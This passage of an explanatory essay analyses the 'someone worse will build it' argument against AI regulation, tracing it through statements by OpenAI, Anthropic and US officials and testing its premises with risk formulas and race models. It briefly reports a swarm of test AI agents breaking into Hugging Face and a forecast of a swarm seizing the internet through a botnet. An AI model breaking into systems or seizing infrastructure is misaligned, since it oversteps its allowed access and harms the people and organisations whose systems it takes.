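# "If we don't build it, someone worse will": the logic of an argument against AI regulation

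## What the argument says and where it came from

AI companies and their supporters have used the argument "If we don't build it, someone worse will" for more than a decade to explain why people who think advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous should build it anyway, and sometimes why governments should not slow those people down. They reason that very powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part, and that if a careful company stands aside or slows down, a less careful one will lead instead and everyone will be in more danger. On this reasoning, the careful company should build AI and stay in front, and rules that slow it down do harm.

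That last sentence contains two conclusions that are easy to confuse. "We should build" is advice to a company, which cannot control its rivals and so looks for its best option assuming they carry on. "Rules that slow us do harm" is a claim about governments, which can change what the rivals do, at least those within their reach. The second conclusion follows from the first only if the rules would hold back the careful company more than the careless ones. Anyone who doubts that can consistently accept the first conclusion and reject the second. Someone can also accept the second without accepting the first. A senator, for example, may oppose the rules because they cost money, or because of China, and have no opinion on which company deserves to lead.

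### The frontier, catastrophe and the lead

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that the law should target these large businesses directly instead of trying to define a dangerous model. This approach still needs a rule for which companies to include. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

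In this debate, catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of a whole society or worse, not the wrong or biased answers that AI products already give. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two routes to it: an AI system might strategically pursue dangerous goals, or it might make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. The Decoder reported that by 2026 Anthropic wanted mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

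In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that misbehaved as badly but was more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his guess.

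A lead is the time, usually measured in months, by which one developer is ahead of the next. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of a later essay by Amodei, he says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With leads that short, he could call a six-week delay "very substantial".

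People who make the argument give several reasons why a lead of a few months matters for safety, and only some of them require being first. The most direct is to keep a bad actor from getting there first, since whoever does may have great power over everyone else. A developer with a lead can also spend some of it on precautions without falling behind. Finally, a company that wants to study dangerous systems needs to have them, though for that it only has to be near the front.

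The last answer is influence. Amodei calls his version the "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes him asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Those companies then "become much more interested". He thinks this works best when a company is ahead and to some extent when it is behind, but has the drawback that a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field.

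### From Altman's email to Amodei's essays

Sam Altman made an early and very plain version of the argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men had founded with others after the exchange. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes the email, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the full text.

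Altman committed himself there to the premises that AI will arrive whatever any one group does and that it matters who builds it first. He cast Google as the worse rival but gave no reason. Musk had a reason, according to his testimony at the trial in April 2026. He said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had brushed off his worries in 2015 and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark. This is only his side of it, since he was a litigant describing a private conversation eleven years later.

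At the end of the email, Altman wrote that the new lab would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he had asked Musk two months earlier for help with an open letter urging the US government to regulate. So in the same 2015 message, Altman endorsed "we should build" and rejected "rules that slow us do harm". Musk's lawyers call all this bait, and they accuse OpenAI of later helping to kill a California safety bill. These are an opponent's allegations, and even if they are true, they bear on Altman's sincerity and not on the email's logic, because wanting to beat Google is compatible with wanting a law that binds Google too.

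Who counts as the "careful developer" and who as the "worse rival" has since changed depending on who is speaking. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and his colleague Greg Brockman. He said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across the whole range of human tasks. But he added that the proposed ownership structure would allow Musk to do the same, as the text at Internal Tech Emails shows. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, recounts that Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative.

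Anthropic's founding rationale, published on 8 March 2023, is a somewhat different argument, though readers often take it for the same one. In its *Core views*, Anthropic argued that safety research has to happen on frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them is likely to produce compelling evidence of it. Using another company's model from outside would not be enough, because researchers have to retrain the model and examine its internal workings. Too much caution would therefore leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier".

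Anthropic warned in that essay that competitive races could push companies or nations to release untrustworthy systems, but it did not claim that a worse company would take its place if it stopped. The research premise would hold even if every rival were as careful as Anthropic, since somebody would still have to study the systems. The premise also supports the more modest aim of staying close to the front. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only when the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

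On 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought such systems might pose an existential risk, but gave two reasons for building them anyway. The benefits would be enormous, and it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" their creation. They argued that the rewards are large, the cost falls each year and the number of builders is growing, so stopping would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They concluded, "So we have to get it right."

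This is the premise of inevitability, with reasons that the 2015 email did not give. But even if nobody can stop superintelligence, OpenAI improves matters by joining in only if it does the job better than whoever would otherwise do it, or at least makes the others do it better. The post leaves that step out. It does propose rules, including an international authority modelled on the IAEA, the body that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their release. It also suggests a yearly limit on how fast frontier capability may grow. Companies working below a high threshold would be exempt. The post thus repeats the claim that "we should build" but not the claim that "rules that slow us do harm", at least for the most powerful systems.

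OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, went further and denied that it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop AGI forever. "Desirable" introduces a separate reason, because someone who expects great benefits from AI has grounds to build it even without any rivals.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the values and character the company wants its AI model to have, gives the version of the argument that explicitly includes a worse rival. Anthropic describes its position there as a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. This commits Anthropic to the claim that there is a safety gap, a real difference in the chance of catastrophe depending on who leads. The case also depends on powerful AI coming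 regardless. For support, Anthropic cites its core views of 2023, which argued for something narrower.

By September 2026, the rival in Amodei's argument had shifted from other American companies to foreign states, China above all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a decision not to build would deprive humanity of the benefits of AI or just leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This premise doesn't depend on how careful Google, OpenAI or any other American company is. Yet he also thought it reckless to rush, and the essay argues for slowing down. The American Conservative, while attacking the plan as a cartel, quotes the passage where Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

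Two months later, in November, Amodei rejected the simplest reading of his company's strategy, writing that the race to the top does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than ...". He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons is the "someone worse will" argument. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a good test, because a person who builds only because others will would have to answer yes. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would answer no. If so, Amodei's argument depends heavily on the benefits, and less on a worse rival than the slogan suggests.

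### Who holds which conclusion in December 2026

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of several leading laboratories spoke publicly about AI regulation within hours of one another. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects their statements. Amodei asked Congress for legislation, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

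Altman and Brockman published a vaguer memo about the law the same day. OpenAI wants "common standards" for superintelligence so that more careful developers are not at a commercial disadvantage, but it leaves open who would enforce them. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that in September Altman had welcomed a federal framework and added that companies need not wait for legislation before they act. Saying that the labs want binding law is therefore accurate for Anthropic, fair for Microsoft's AI chief, and a little generous for the others. None of them has given up the first conclusion. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, though they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

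The opposition to rules now comes mainly from Washington and from parts of the industry outside the leading laboratories. Asked about a slowdown on 13 September, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way: "whoever wins with AI wins." The same day Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, wrote that developers were free to slow down but that their competitors "won't, including our nation's adversaries." Huang and Isaac report both remarks in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Beijing was not keen on a slowdown either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei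 and Allen noted that by 2 December there were no new laws.

Cornyn starts from the same premise as Altman did in 2015, that a competitor will not stop, but he leaves out the careful company. Trump fears that China will win, whether or not it would be careless with AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small firms cannot. He thinks the rules would protect the companies that present themselves as careful, whereas the original worry was that rules would hold them back. Sacks also gives little weight to the idea that cautious companies have a duty to build. In September he told the laboratories that if they were so afraid of superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

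## The argument premise by premise

Cornyn, Trump and Sacks each use only part of the argument, and the companies often do the same. To test whether the whole argument holds together, the reconstruction below combines the parts into the strongest version they allow. Nobody quoted so far has made the argument in this form, and several of the people who supplied parts of it would reject its conclusion.

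1. The technology will arrive at about the same time whether or not this company builds it.
2. If this company does not lead, a less careful one will.
3. How careful the leader is will largely decide how things turn out.

So this company should lead.

4. The rule slows this company more than it slows its rivals.
5. The rule's direct gain in safety is smaller than the harm from the lost lead.

So the rule is harmful.

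Premise 1 is a claim about how soon AI would arrive without the company, as well as whether it would arrive at all. If the company's absence delayed the technology by five years, governments and researchers could use that time, and staying out might be the better choice even if a careless company eventually took the lead. Nobody would gain much from a three-week delay.

Premise 2 contains two claims: that somebody else will take the lead, and that this somebody is less careful. If only the first is true, a company has no safety reason to stay in front. Premise 3 is that this difference in care changes the outcome. It fails if the technology is about equally dangerous in anyone's hands. It also fails if precautions work but the danger comes from the most careless developer near the frontier, regardless of who is first.

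Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, the conclusion "should lead" depends on the ethical assumption that a company ought to do whatever makes catastrophe least likely. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a dangerous thing, no matter who else is building it, can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

Premise 4, the uneven burden, introduces the rule. A law might require developers to test each new model for six weeks before release, to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A rival outside the law's reach would gain six weeks on the careful developer. But the tests may also catch a dangerous model, and premises 1 to 4 don't establish how much that is worth, so without premise 5 the argument shows only that the rule has a drawback.

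### Three kinds of worse rival

The worse rival can be another company in the same country, a foreign developer, or the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The premises apply quite differently to each.

Google was the domestic rival in Altman's 2015 email. A national law can reach a company like that as easily as it can reach the careful developer. Amodei made this point in early 2025, in a ChinaTalk interview with Jordan Schneider after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", he said, naming OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI. He thought even the threat of a law helps, because when one company behaves visibly better, regulators have a reason to go after the others. To defend premise 4 in the case of a domestic rival, one needs a further reason why the same law would hurt the careful company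 more. Sacks's remark that big laboratories absorb fixed costs better than small firms is such a reason, but it helps the argument only if the careful developer is a small firm.

Premise 4 is much easier to defend when the rival is foreign. Amodei described relations between the United States and China to Schneider as "Hobbesian international anarchy", meaning that no authority stands above both. An American law on AI laboratories does not directly bind a laboratory in Hangzhou.

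However, "worse" then refers less to carelessness in the laboratory than to what a government would do with powerful AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that AI would free the Communist Party from its dependence on human enforcers and so allow repression on a far greater scale. It also notes that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. These dangers are different, because a dictatorship could keep perfect control of its AI and use it to stay in power permanently. Anyone who uses the argument against China has to say whether that outcome counts as a catastrophe, because the answer may greatly change the size of the safety gap.

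Makers of open-weight models can do harm without leading the field. As Anthropic points out, once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, users can strip out the safeguards, and any government or criminal can use what remains. A model released six months behind the frontier still gives everyone the abilities that the frontier had six months earlier. This fits premise 3 badly, because the leader can't prevent it by being careful. The leader can at most use its head start to help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, and according to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025.

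Amodei was less inclined to treat openness as a separate problem when he spoke to Schneider. He called the security difference between open and closed models "overblown" for some purposes and said that a model's power matters most. He did not want a very powerful model to reach China, whether by theft or by release.

One developer can belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI (2025), in a submission to the White House, described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". But the argument works only if its premises are all true of the same rival. Suppose someone defends premise 2 by pointing to a reckless American competitor, and premise 4 by pointing out that Chinese companies can ignore American law. The American competitor would have to obey the law, and although the Chinese company would not, nobody has yet shown that it would take the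 lead.

### What the companies have actually asserted

The OpenAI submission comes closer to making the whole argument than any of the company's other public statements on regulation. Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, signed it on 13 March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that "is not wide and is narrowing". It also warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that those models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud. These claims cover premise 2 and imply premises 1 and 3.

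It also states premise 4. OpenAI listed the AI laws that American states were trying to pass as one of China's advantages, because these are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. It asked Washington to shield companies that joined a voluntary federal programme from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, a California safety bill that never became law.

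The submission does not discuss what SB 1047 would have done for safety. It mentions the bill only as an example of the state rules from which companies need relief. OpenAI could have made a respectable case for premise 5 by arguing that a binding law might add little if the testing and technical standards in the voluntary programme caught most of the danger.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI did make an argument of that form about a different rule. Companies that sell cloud software to the federal government need a security approval under a programme called FedRAMP. OpenAI complained that approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months commercially, "with no clear evidence of additional protection for government data". Whether or not this is right, it is a complete argument, because OpenAI gives the length of the delay and denies that the delay has any benefit. The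 submission has no matching sentence about state AI safety laws.

Anthropic stated premises 1 to 3 more clearly when it explained why it had dropped a promise to pause development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining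 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The policy's argument is also against pausing unilaterally, and it does not include premise 4. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. It promises to follow some of the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

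The same passage is also in tension with premise 3. Anthropic says it made the change because the overall risk depends on many developers, not just one. The more the risk depends on other developers, the less a leader can reduce it by being careful, and the less its lead matters.

In *2028*, Anthropic expects that governments in a neck-and-neck race with China might hesitate to adopt policies for responsible AI "for fear of falling behind". Premise 4 therefore appears there as something that frightened governments will believe. Anthropic proposes slowing China down with tighter limits on advanced chips and action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models by training on their outputs. It thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

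Amodei had reasoned similarly in the ChinaTalk interview. He told Schneider that people object to AI laws by saying that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead", and called this argument "absolutely correct". But he also said that if export controls put America two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front. With a lead that long, he thought safety was worth the delay, which is the opposite of premise 5. He added that the plan might prove futile.

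| Statement | 1. Arrives anyway | 2. Worse rival leads | 3. Leader's care decides | 4. Uneven burden | 5. Gain smaller than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, submission of 2025 | Implied | Stated, of China | Implied | Stated, of China | Absent |
| Amodei to Schneider, 2025 | Stated, of China | Stated, of China | Implied | Accepted for China, denied for Western companies | Denied if the lead is long |
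| Anthropic, *2028* | Implied | Stated, of China | Stated in part | Only as a fear governments may have | Absent |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Implied | Stated | Stated in part | Absent | Absent |

### How the fifth premise disappears

Nobody in the table states premise 5 about a law on AI safety. Usually the speaker uses an adjective instead, as when OpenAI wrote of "overly burdensome" state laws. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Calling a rule unnecessary implies that nothing would be lost by removing it, and calling it overly burdensome implies that its burden outweighs its benefits. In both cases the speaker assumes the result of a comparison they have not made. Some barriers probably are unnecessary, but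 one has to look at a particular rule to find out.

People often take a similar shortcut with premise 4. The argument requires that a rule slow the careful developer relative to its rivals, but they claim only that it slows the careful developer. OpenAI makes both kinds of claim in one document. Its remark about enforcement is relative, but its complaint that a patchwork of state laws "risks bogging down innovation" is absolute, and would be just as true if the laws slowed every developer equally.

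Slowing down is different from losing a lead, because a law that delays both developers by three months leaves the lead between them unchanged. Whether a developer keeps its lead depends on how much its competitors slow down as well as how much it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei relies on this when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may be too optimistic that anyone can arrange this, but the idea is coherent.

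### A small model of the risk

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together and what premise 5 has to compare. Let q be the chance that the careful developer leads, c the risk of catastrophe if it does, and w the risk if the worse rival does. If one or the other is sure to lead, the rival's chance is 1 − q, and the overall risk is

R = qc + (1 − q)w.

The safety gap is w − c. Premises 2 and 3 together say that it is large.

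A rule may change all three numbers. Call the new ones q′, c′ and w′, so that the risk under the rule is q′c′ + (1 − q′)w′. To separate the rule's direct effect from its effect on the lead, imagine that it works in two stages. To begin with, developers become safer, but each keeps its old chance of leading. The risk falls by

q(c − c′) + (1 − q)(w − w′).

This is the direct gain. After that the lead moves. The careful developer loses q − q′ of its chance of leading and the rival picks it up, and every point that changes hands raises the risk in proportion to the gap between the two. The relevant gap is the one that remains with the rule in force, so the increase is

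(q − q′)(w′ − c′).

Adding the two stages together gives the whole change in risk. The rule does harm if, and only if,

(q − q′)(w′ − c′) > q(c − c′) + (1 − q)(w − w′).

This is premise 5 in symbols. The left side is the drop in the chance of leading, multiplied by the safety gap that remains. The right side is the direct reduction in risk with q held at its old value.

Using the old gap, w − c, on the left is an easy mistake. A law that makes the rival much safer narrows the gap, so it matters less that the rival is now more likely to lead. Multiplying the lost lead by the old gap therefore overstates the harm from losing it.

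### Some invented numbers

The figures below are made up to show how the formula behaves. Nobody knows the real values of c and w, and informed people disagree widely about them.

| Case | q | c | w | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Rule that only costs the careful developer its lead | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Rule that makes both developers safer | 40% | 9% | 14% | 12% |
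| Rule that makes only the careful developer safer, at break-even | 41.7% | 8% | 20% | 15% |

Opponents of regulation have in mind the rule that cuts q to 30% and does nothing else. The careful developer's chance falls by 20 points and, with a gap of 10 points, the risk rises by 2 points. Opponents would be right to oppose a real rule like this, because it would only delay the careful developer, without improving safety.

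A rule that covers both developers might still reduce the careful one's lead, cutting q to 40%. The smaller lead would add half a point of risk, which is 10% of the remaining 5-point gap. But the rule would directly remove 3.5 points, mostly from the rival, which had more room to improve. The risk would drop to 12%, so the rule is a good one even though premise 4 is true of it.

The rule would reduce risk however much of its lead the careful developer lost. Even if the rule drove that developer out of the race, making the rival certain to lead, the risk would be 14%, still below the original 15%. More generally, whatever happens to q, a rule cannot increase the overall risk in this model if it brings the rival's risk below today's overall risk and doesn't make the careful developer more dangerous than the rival.

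The last case, in which the rule lowers only c, to 8%, is roughly what happens when the rival is abroad and the law does not apply to it. The direct gain is just 1 point, because the careful developer leads only half the time. The gap between the two developers widens to 12 points, because only the careful one has become safer. One divided by 12 is about 8.3%, so the rule does harm only if it lowers q by more than 8.3 points. It is hard to say whether a real safety rule would lower q that much, but in this case, at least, the opponents have an argument.

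A more effective rule can lower q further before it does harm. If it halved the careful developer's risk, from 10% to 5%, it could lower q by up to 16.7 points. If the rival is worse, the rule has less room to lower q. Suppose someone counts permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe and therefore puts w at 30% for China instead of 20%. The rule that lowers c to 8% would then do harm if it lowered q by more than 4.5 points. This may be a large part of why people who worry most about China object to rules that others find harmless, even when both groups agree about what the rules do.

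Premises 2 and 3 don't require c to be small. Both would hold for a company that believed its own AI had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 60% chance. So the claim that someone worse will build it is no evidence that the better developer is safe. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that fear of losing to a rival could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

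If a rule slows every developer equally and so leaves q unchanged, the left side of the inequality is zero. The rule can then do harm only by making the developers themselves more dangerous, which is possible. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that it is common for regulations to "backfire or worsen the problem they are intended to solve". If a badly written law kept safety researchers busy with paperwork and raised c from 10% to 11%, the risk would rise to 15.5% with no change in the lead. But this is an ordinary objection to bad laws, and it applies whether or not there is a worse rival. Amodei concludes from it that rules should be simple and light, and he says in the same essay that government action will be necessary to some extent.

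### What the model leaves out

The formula relies on premise 1 because it assumes that somebody is sure to build the technology. Suppose instead that the careful company quits and that this leaves a 30% chance that nobody builds it within ten years. The risk over those ten years is then 70% of 20%, or 14%, against 15% if the company had stayed. Quitting would be slightly safer over the decade, even if any company that did build the technology first were a careless one. The danger would remain afterwards, but people would have had longer to prepare for it. So the argument depends on the technology arriving at about the same time whether or not the company quits, and it is not enough that the technology will arrive eventually.

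Companies also describe delays in weeks and months, while the model uses a change in q, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. A six-month delay might hardly change who finishes first if the careful developer has the two-year lead that Schneider's interviewee hypothesized, but it would put a developer with a four-month lead behind. With an American lead over China of only months, a long mandatory delay on one side could matter a good deal, but a two-week delay probably would not. A company's estimate that a rule will delay it by six weeks is useful, but premise 5 also requires an estimate of how much that delay would change q.

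Finally, the model treats c as independent of the length of the lead, and supporters of the argument can fairly object to that. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely partly because it could later "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right. If he is right, a rule that shortens the lead may raise c even though the careful developer stays in front. If only c changes, from 10% to 12%, the risk rises from 15% to 16%, and a calculation based only on changes in q would not include that increase.

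But trying to win also affects c and w. Rendall and colleagues argue that an all-out race would leave less time to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and would draw money and people away from safety research. Suppose the careful developer races harder and raises its chance of leading from 50% to 60%, but the hurry raises its own risk from 10% to 13% and its rival's from 20% to 22%. The overall risk then rises from 15% to 16.6%, even though the careful developer is more likely to win and is still the safer of the two.

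## The reply that the same premises support rules for everyone

The developer in the last example hurries because it expects its rival to hurry and cannot control what the rival does. A legislature can set rules for both, at least within its own borders. Many people who accept premises 1 to 3 therefore conclude that the argument counts against unilateral restraint, which means slowing down alone while rivals remain free to continue, but not against a binding rule. They argue that a legal requirement on every developer within its reach, with penalties for breach, would change what the rivals do.

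### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Suppose companies A and B each have to choose between slowing down and racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

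An executive at A who says "if we slow down, they won't" is right here. The same executive should also welcome a law that makes both companies slow down, since it would raise A from 2 to 3. A company that gives its rivals as its only reason for racing needs another reason to oppose such a law.

The law needs a penalty. A company gains one point by racing whatever the other does, so the expected penalty must exceed one point, and if regulators catch only half the offenders, the fine itself must exceed two. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's September plan, in which companies would agree to let outside evaluators monitor them. Amodei had compared these evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf answers that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

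The problem becomes much easier if the payoff for racing against a company that has slowed down is only 2.5, perhaps because the executives are frightened of what they are building and would rather share a safe success than win a dangerous race. Each company would then race only if it suspected the other would. Inspectors who told each company truthfully what the other was doing might be enough, without any fines. It is hard to know which of these games the companies are playing, and it may differ from pair to pair.

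The payoffs also leave out everybody except the two companies. Two bakeries that agreed to bake half as much bread might both end up richer, but their customers would be worse off. So the fact that AI companies want a rule is poor evidence that the public should want it. The public's reason to want one is that slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely, the direct gain in premise 5.

### A third company outside the law's reach

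Now suppose that company C, in a country where the law does not apply, races whatever A and B do. C takes some of their business and perhaps their lead, and it takes more if they slow down. If each of them loses x points to C when both slow and y points when both race, they still prefer the law as long as 3 − x is greater than 2 − y. This means that each must lose less than one extra point to C by slowing down.

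| | Each gets if both slow | Each gets if both race | Do A and B want the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third company | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| C far behind (x = 0.5, y = 0.25) | 2.5 | 1.75 | Yes |
| C close behind (x = 2, y = 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | No |

That an outsider exists is therefore not enough to defeat the law. But if C is close behind, A and B together are in the position A was in alone, and the original argument applies to the pair.

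A government can reduce x by denying C the chips it needs, choosing a shorter delay, or persuading C's government to pass a similar law. If C makes progress mainly by copying A's and B's models, slowing A and B will also slow C, so x may be smaller than it looks.

### How much safety a race uses up

Real companies can also choose how many precautions to take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

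A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and it then gets about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore better for the follower whenever es is greater than d. To stay in front, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than d/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

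With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, the chance rises to 80% if the teams hate each other (e = 1), and it is zero if enmity is 0.2 or less.

Adding teams reduces safety. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again capped at 1. Going from two teams to five therefore cuts safety by 60% if the cap doesn't apply. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information raises the danger. Teams that learn they are closely matched choose lower safety levels than teams that have to guess.

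The model has no regulator, but adding one is easy. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 without a law and the follower gets half of that, 0.2. Under a law that forces both teams to full safety, the leader still wins, but the payoffs rise to 1 and 0.5, so even the losing team is better off.

If the law instead binds only the leader, the follower overtakes it, as opponents of regulation predict, but to do so the follower only has to lower its safety to just under 0.8. Although the leader loses its place, the chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 60% when there was no law.

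This result depends on both teams being equally afraid of a disaster, which people who worry about a worse rival would deny. If the follower instead takes no precautions whatever happens, the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less. A law that demands more from the leader alone then lets the follower win, and the follower's AI is certain to cause a disaster. The reason for the rival's carelessness therefore matters a great deal. The rival will probably cut fewer corners when the leader slows down if it was cutting them to keep up, but not if it doesn't believe in the danger.

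### When a rule overshoots

Some risks are worth taking, and a rule against them does harm even if everyone obeys it. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to work out which risks those are, using a model in which teams race to reach AI supremacy in some field. The race takes a number of rounds. Each round brings a small income, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. Safe teams pay a cost every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams avoid that cost and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have earned. The model includes a simple form of regulation, a chance in each round that an unsafe team is found out and loses that round's income. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns the most.

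In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. If both teams are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but lose their winnings with probability p. When p is greater than 1 − 1/s, the teams are therefore better off if both play safe. But a safe team loses the prize to an unsafe one, and fear of this keeps teams from settling on safety until p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

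| Chance of disaster if unsafe (s = 1.5) | Better for the teams together | What the teams end up doing | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | May lower welfare |
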